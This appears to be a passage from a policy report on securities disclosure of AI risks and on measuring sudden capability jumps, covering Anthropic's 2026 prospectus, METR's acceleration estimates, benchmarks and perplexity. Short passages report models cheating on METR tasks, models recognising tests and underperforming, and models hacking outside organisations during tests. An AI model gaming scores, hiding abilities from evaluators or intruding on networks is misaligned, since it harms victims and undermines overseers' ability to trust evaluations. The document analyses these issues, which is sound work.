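Critics argue that early disclosure helps attackers. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with Item 1.05, BlackCat complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the breach. In May 2025, the American Bankers Association and four other financial trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal the item, arguing that it gives extortionists another threat and interferes with confidential reports to the authorities. BlackCat's complaint supports the point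 about extortion. It is much weaker evidence that filings help anyone break into a system, because a company may leave out technical details whose disclosure would hinder its response.

### The European duty to publish

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to significantly affect the share price. It can concern a future event if there are reasonable grounds to expect that event.

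In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), a case about a chief executive's planned resignation, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an earlier directive as requiring a realistic prospect that a future event would occur. It held that a larger potential effect on the share price does not lower that requirement. Under *Basic*, a 2% chance of a disaster large enough to destroy the company could be material in the United States, but it would probably fail the European test because nobody could reasonably expect the disaster to happen.

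A European company may delay publication if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Until 5 June 2026, it also had to show that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. From that date, the EU's Listing Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires that the information not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same matter. A company that has told investors its next product is on schedule therefore cannot delay disclosing that the schedule has slipped. If the information leaks, the company must publish it as soon as possible.

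The Listing Act also removed the duty to publish intermediate steps in a long process, such as each stage of a merger negotiation. A company now publishes the final event and must keep the earlier steps confidential until then. This spares investors a series of uncertain announcements, but they may hear nothing while the company is making a major decision.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It published the prospectus on 26 October, amended it in November and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus carries stricter liability than most company statements. If it contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving intent to deceive.

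SEC staff review a prospectus and may ask for changes, but the agency does not vouch for the final document. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. The SEC does not test AI models to check what companies write about them.

The rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares, and Anthropic's description ran to about 94 pages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the damages from a catastrophic incident might be too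 large to insure.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. The length of the risk section is little evidence against him, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and so have good reason to include remote ones.

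A company cannot safely describe a risk as hypothetical once it has materialised. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed user data on its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue over this. An AI developer has a similar problem if it warns that its models "may" escape control when one already has. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from autonomous AI.

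The first amendment, on 2 November, contained a more specific warning about capability. Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had not identified any current model as crossing that threshold but was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately.

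Three days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an investigation inside the company. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's test is whether progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is plausibly the cause.

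METR's estimate is consistent with her reading but does not prove it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the true figure could be below two. METR also published its report with redactions, so investors could compare Anthropic's "may imminently" with an outside estimate but could not examine all the evidence behind that estimate.

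Anthropic's financial disclosures were much more exact. Its 2 November amendment reported third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million and commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a further amendment eight days later raised the commitments to $900.9 billion. Anthropic did give one figure on capability, reporting that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That figure measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes.

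Securities law also limits how old a company's financial statements can be. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* calculates that the accounts to 30 June would have become too old on 13 November, so an offering that took effect on or after that date needed newer ones. The law sets no similar limit for a developer's safety tests, so a company could publish up-to-date accounts alongside an assessment of a model it had already replaced.

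### Unreleased models and incidents

Investors are less likely to hear about a model that a developer keeps internal than about one it is about to sell, whose abilities it usually advertises. In August, Anthropic published a risk report describing an internal system it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". No item of Form 8-K requires a listed company to report that it has a stronger unreleased model or that it has raised its risk estimate.

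Incidents can fall outside the rules too. Item 1.05 covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own information systems or the data on them. If a developer's model breaks into somebody else's network, the victim may have to report the intrusion, but the developer must report it under Item 1.05 only if its own systems or data are also at risk and the incident is material to the developer.

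This gap already matters for listed companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Google's parent is so large that three intrusions would probably not be material to its investors, however serious they were for the victims. Anthropic, still unlisted, had announced on its website on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are separate from securities law and use different tests.

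### The training delay of 30 November

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on his personal website that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) nor *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) mentions a filing with the SEC. Form 8-K does not require companies to report a change to a training schedule, though Anthropic may have filed voluntarily under Item 7.01 or 8.01.

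If the delay was material, Nasdaq's rule would still have required prompt publication by a method that satisfies Regulation FD. In 2013, after the chief executive of Netflix had posted viewing figures on his personal Facebook page, the SEC accepted that companies could use social media for such disclosures, but only if they had told investors which channels to watch. Without that notice, an executive's personal page would probably not be enough. The same reasoning applies to a personal website, so whether Amodei's essay was enough would depend on what Anthropic had told investors beforehand and how else it distributed the news.

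It is unclear whether the delay was material. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, but the essay also set out other plans, and one day's move in a newly listed share is poor evidence of how investors valued any one of them. A six-week delay might cost little if customers keep buying existing models, but much more if a competitor uses the time to overtake them.

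Training had been due to start in November, and Amodei said the delay had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company had therefore probably decided on the delay some time before announcing it. If it decided before selling the shares, investors could ask whether the prospectus should have mentioned the delay, and the answer would again depend on whether the delay was material.

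Investors unhappy with such a decision can sell, but they have little power to reverse it. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic's next mandatory periodic report, its annual report, is due at the end of March 2027, more than two months after the postponed training is supposed to begin.

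## Telling a sudden capability gain from ordinary progress

A stock exchange can tell how far the market has fallen by comparing two prices. Comparing two AI models is harder. Newer models are nearly always better, so a jump trigger should fire only when a model is better than the usual pace of progress would explain. Capability tests are also much less exact than prices. A usable definition of a jump has to allow for both problems:

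jump = (observed gain − expected gain) ÷ measurement error

The expected gain is the usual pace multiplied by the time since the last check. The measurement error is the standard error of the observed gain, roughly the difference that chance in testing would typically produce. A result near zero means that the observed gain is close to the expected gain. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

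### The expected path

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, is a good test of the definition because it was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and 464 days later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00, a gain of 3.8 points. At that pace, the top score would have risen by about 0.7 points in the 84 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. o1-preview scored 135.77, a gain of 5.8 points.

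Epoch gives o1-preview a 90% interval of 132.21 to 139.26, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. The size of the jump depends on what pace of progress is considered normal.

| Pace taken as normal | Points a year | Gain due in 84 days | Unexplained gain | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models | 6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
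| Epoch's trend for reasoning models | 14 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Epoch's earlier estimate for the period after April 2024 | 15 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

o1-preview was a clear jump compared with the first pace of progress, but compared with the last it was a fairly good model that arrived slightly early. Epoch calculated the last two paces from models that came later, so nobody could have used them when o1-preview was released in September 2024.

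Hindsight also affects the range of scores that counts as normal. Epoch fitted its non-reasoning trend to models released as late as February 2025. The 90% prediction band around that trend ran from about 127 to 138 in mid-September 2024, so o1-preview falls inside it. A straight line fitted to the same scores, but only for the five record-setting models available before o1-preview, predicts 129.2 for its release date, with a 90% interval of about 125.6 to 132.8. o1-preview scored well above that interval, although allowing for errors in the five scores would widen it. The full o1 model, released that December, scored 142.67, more than three points above even Epoch's band.

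Whether a gain looks sudden also depends on the period used as the baseline. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for as long. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. A developer who had treated that year as normal would have expected almost no progress and would have seen the next few months as a series of jumps.

Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It tested each curve by repeatedly fitting it to earlier AI models and checking how well it predicted later ones. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise and then progress two to three times faster.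 Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine a precise rate.

That uncertainty makes it hard to choose a baseline for a jump trigger. If a developer measures gains against an accelerating curve, ever larger gains count as expected, and the trigger may not fire during the runaway progress it was meant to catch. Limit Up-Limit Down has the same weakness when a share price falls slowly enough for the price band to follow it. A pace fixed in advance avoids this problem but goes out of date, as the point thresholds of the first stock-market circuit breaker did.

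The fourth measure, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models intensively. A developer worried about models giving advice on pathogens would have little reason to assume that this ability improves in the same way.

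### GPT-6 Astra on two measures

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its ECI score of 167 was 4.5 points above the 162.48 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored on 9 June. At 14 to 15 points a year, scores would have risen 3.3 to 3.5 points in those 86 days. The remaining gain of about one point is much smaller than the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, which has a 90% interval of 159.33 to 165.76.

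Astra also falls inside Epoch's prediction band for that date, which runs from 161.99 to 170.83 around a central estimate of 165.29. To exceed the band, a model would have had to score about 5.5 points, or nearly five months of progress at the usual pace, above the central estimate. A trigger based on the band would therefore miss a model three or four months ahead of the trend.

Even the 4.5-point gain is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new data about one model can change another's score. In an earlier edition, Fable 5 scored 161.00. A developer who compared that score with Astra's 167 would have found a gain of 6 points, of which 1.5 came from Epoch's revision. A rule that uses the index needs to take both scores from the same edition.

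ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. The best score rose from 30.16% on 24 July, when ARC Prize tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to 62.7% on 3 September, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, calls this "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

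A jump trigger set at 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 would have fired for Astra, but a trigger based on the ECI would not have. These results are compatible because the ECI draws on many benchmarks, so a large improvement in one skill may barely move it, while ARC-AGI-3 tests a fairly narrow skill. A developer concerned about a particular danger would probably learn more from a test of that danger than from either measure.

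It is also hard to say how large a gain on ARC-AGI-3 anyone should have expected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, scored 7.8%, and Opus 5 beat it by 22 points 15 days later. Astra then added 32.5 points in 41 days, a slower pace. Because the record is short and scores rose so quickly, a developer could defend almost any expected gain, and could choose a high one to avoid a pause.

### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

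A model's score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps, such as the stages of breaking into a computer network, and the model must complete all of them. If the steps are independent and the model cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is its success rate on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
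|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A small improvement in a model's success rate on each step, from 95% to 99%, takes it from rarely finishing a 50-step task to usually finishing it. Real models can often notice and correct mistakes, so their scores don't follow this pattern exactly. A tester who recorded success on each step would still see the change coming much earlier than one who recorded only finished tasks.

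This calculation was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) applied the term to abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tests such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

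Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the apparent suddenness of capability gains came from the choice of score. If a test gives credit only when every digit of a sum is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will score near zero for a long time, and then its score will rise quickly. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly.

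Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even with scores that gave partial credit. The one-off rise in Epoch's 2026 finding is a different kind of break, because it came with a change in how developers trained and ran models. A curve fitted to earlier models would not have included that change.

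The dispute matters less for a pause rule than it may seem. If a dangerous act requires every step to succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger, and society faces a sudden change even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Partial credit is useful mainly as a warning. A developer could use it to decide when to prepare safeguards, and use the all-or-nothing score to decide when to pause.

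### Changes in the test

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the score as much as a new model does. OpenAI showed this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

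OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but its argument is reasonable because its own products use both settings. ARC Prize responded by testing Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. On the same day, Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

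Scores also depend on how much reasoning testers allow. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points instead of 92. That is still very large, but about 40% of the reported rise came from the change of harness.

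If a rule requires testers to use the best tools available, they need to rerun the old model with the new tools at every check, because the tools improve between checks. Otherwise they will credit the new model with a gain that the old one would also have shown with those tools.

A gain from better tools is still a real gain, however. Someone who wants to misuse Sol can use the same settings as OpenAI, so the danger rises without any new release. A level trigger therefore needs tests of the model with the strongest available tools, which show what it can now do. A jump trigger needs a comparison of two models on the same harness, which shows how much the new one adds. If a jump trigger is meant to catch gains from tools, it would instead compare the same model before and after the tools change.

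METR's time horizons have a wider margin of error than the ECI. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have been timed doing, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers almost 11 months of progress. Very long tasks are expensive to build and time, and METR has warned that its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

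METR estimated 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes can overestimate it, since it may only have found a flaw in the scoring. At the same four-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals at least 18 months of progress. A developer that had not chosen a scoring rule in advance could therefore report either a large jump or almost none.

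The opposite error occurs when a model recognises a test and performs worse on it. Its score then understates its ability, and a jump trigger may miss a real gain. If testers later find a way to bring out the hidden ability, the score will rise sharply although the model has not changed. Repeating the test does not help, because the model may behave the same way every time. The standard error in the definition of a jump covers only random variation, not this bias.

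### Perplexity as a shared measure

Most of these problems arise from testing what a finished model can do. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring perplexity, which is simpler and can be done earlier in development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so a lower score is better. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then use further training and other techniques to turn it into a useful product.

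If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three logarithms add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss.

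Pachocki published OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and linked some of them to abilities that appeared at about the same point.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
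| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, as yet unknown |

Perplexity, a measure of a model's prediction error, has two advantages as a trigger. A benchmark becomes useless once models solve nearly all of it, but OpenAI has tracked prediction error through several generations of models. Developers can also measure perplexity before the training that makes a model useful, which gives them more time to act. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and OpenAI later included the idea in its proposal for shared thresholds.

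He acknowledged that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the link with mathematics may not be causal, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. Falling perplexity is therefore a better reason to retest a model than to conclude that it has become dangerous in some particular way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

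Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what developers add after the first stage of training. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI rose 27 points, from 126.19 to 153.31. A jump trigger based on perplexity would not have fired when reasoning models arrived, which is the clearest break in Epoch's data.

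In 2026 the measures diverged in the opposite direction, with OpenAI's log-perplexity falling steeply while the ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. It may be an early sign of gains not yet visible in benchmarks. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, says the shape of OpenAI's graph may instead be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

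Comparing models from different laboratories is harder still, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a measure of this kind, bits per byte.

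Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, reporting that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. It could do this because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data, access that few rivals could expect.

The test text may favour some developers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. Its models may predict that code unusually well if their training data included similar work, and a model trained mainly on other material could look weaker than it is. Diario TI reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures because the code is private. Publishing the code would allow checks, but it would also let developers train on it, after which a low score would mean little. An independent tester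 could avoid this by running every company's models on a secret collection of new text.

The hardest problem for a trigger for sudden jumps is that perplexity has an unknown floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models get closer to the limit. If the floor were a log-perplexity of 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. A trigger set at a fall of 0.05 would miss both. The threshold would have to shrink as models improved, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing the floor.

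## Developers' own rules on re-testing, speed of progress and pausing

Developers' safety policies included triggers for re-testing models after sudden jumps years before OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared measure. The first triggers were based on increases in effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the threshold at twofold. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase.

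### Re-testing after growth in effective compute

Suppose the computation used for training grows 5 times a year, and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as productive. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, and the time it takes to grow by a multiple *m* is

months between tests = 12 × ln(*m*) ÷ ln(15)

| Policy | Multiple | Interval at 15× a year | Interval if algorithms improve 6.3× or 1.8× a year | Time-based back-up |
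|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.1 months | 2.4 to 3.8 months | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.1 months | 4.8 to 7.6 months | Every three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 7.9 months | 6.2 to 9.8 months | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |

The range is wider because algorithmic progress is hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI's 95% interval for how long algorithms take to double in efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

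The back-up triggers were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. At any of these growth rates, Anthropic's three-month deadline for re-testing would usually arrive before effective compute had grown fourfold, so the compute threshold mattered mainly during a large training run. OpenAI's framework set no time limit, but it also called for new tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which it did not define.

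The three multiples would lead to very different amounts of testing within a single training run. Suppose a developer trains a new model for 80 days at a constant rate and ends up using 16 times the effective compute of the last model it tested. OpenAI's rule would require tests on days 10, 20, 40 and 80, and Anthropic's on days 20 and 80. DeepMind's sixfold rule would require only one test, on day 30, although the finished model would have almost three times the effective compute of the version tested.

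All three companies have since moved away from these multiples. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the maximum time between tests to six months, to avoid rushed testing. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, instead requires a risk report every three to six months and an updated analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, requires tests of every frontier model it plans to release, of internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and of smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

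The newer rules cover agents and product updates that a measure of training compute would miss. But words such as "substantially" and "materially" leave the developer to decide whether capabilities have jumped, and the developer can only discover that an update is unexpectedly capable by testing it. The old compute multiples were crude, but they let developers work out in advance when the next test was due.

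### Thresholds on the speed of progress

All three companies also have thresholds for AI research that depend on how fast models improve, whatever level they have reached. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches that level if it causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months.

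Anthropic's benchmark is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. An earlier version of its policy measured progress in effective compute, which Anthropic estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of that growth in one year would be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The company has since changed the test. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report.

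*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current definition. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace. It compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

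Google DeepMind's framework has a comparable level, and gives twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example.

Faster work by researchers does not necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, models may not improve twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many they can run at once.

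A doubling in the pace of progress also takes time to show up in test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising about 14 points a year. Each model's score has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes the standard error of the difference between two scores about 2.8 points. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the extra gain would take about five months to reach twice the standard error of the difference. A fivefold acceleration would take about five weeks. Scoring more models would shorten both times, but the research behind the improvement would already be finished by the time the scores showed it.

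### Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled

For most of 2026, Anthropic maintained that it had not reached the threshold. METR (2026) found the company's February case on automated research inadequate. The company's report concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. METR also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, as well as measures that would give earlier warning.

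In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, thought the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

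Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. METR's investigation inside the company ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it could include models that Anthropic finished after its August report. The estimates below use different measures and periods.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2× |
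| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97× |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5× |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR, Anthropic's models only, November | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, models from all developers, November | 1.4× |

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Its main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the result was higher than the Haiku figure because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between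 July and October. Mowshowitz notes that data from the public models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

The estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower.

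METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

These figures do not clearly meet Anthropic's definition. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so Anthropic would have worked at about 1.18 times the old pace without it. The actual pace, 1.9 times the old one, is only 1.6 times as fast as that. METR's baseline is also an average for March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without AI. However, METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next year, which supports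 the condition about greater acceleration to come, although METR was not confident in that finding.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it by that date.

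On 10 November, in the prospectus amendment that also raised its spending commitments, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold's definition allows for expected progress.

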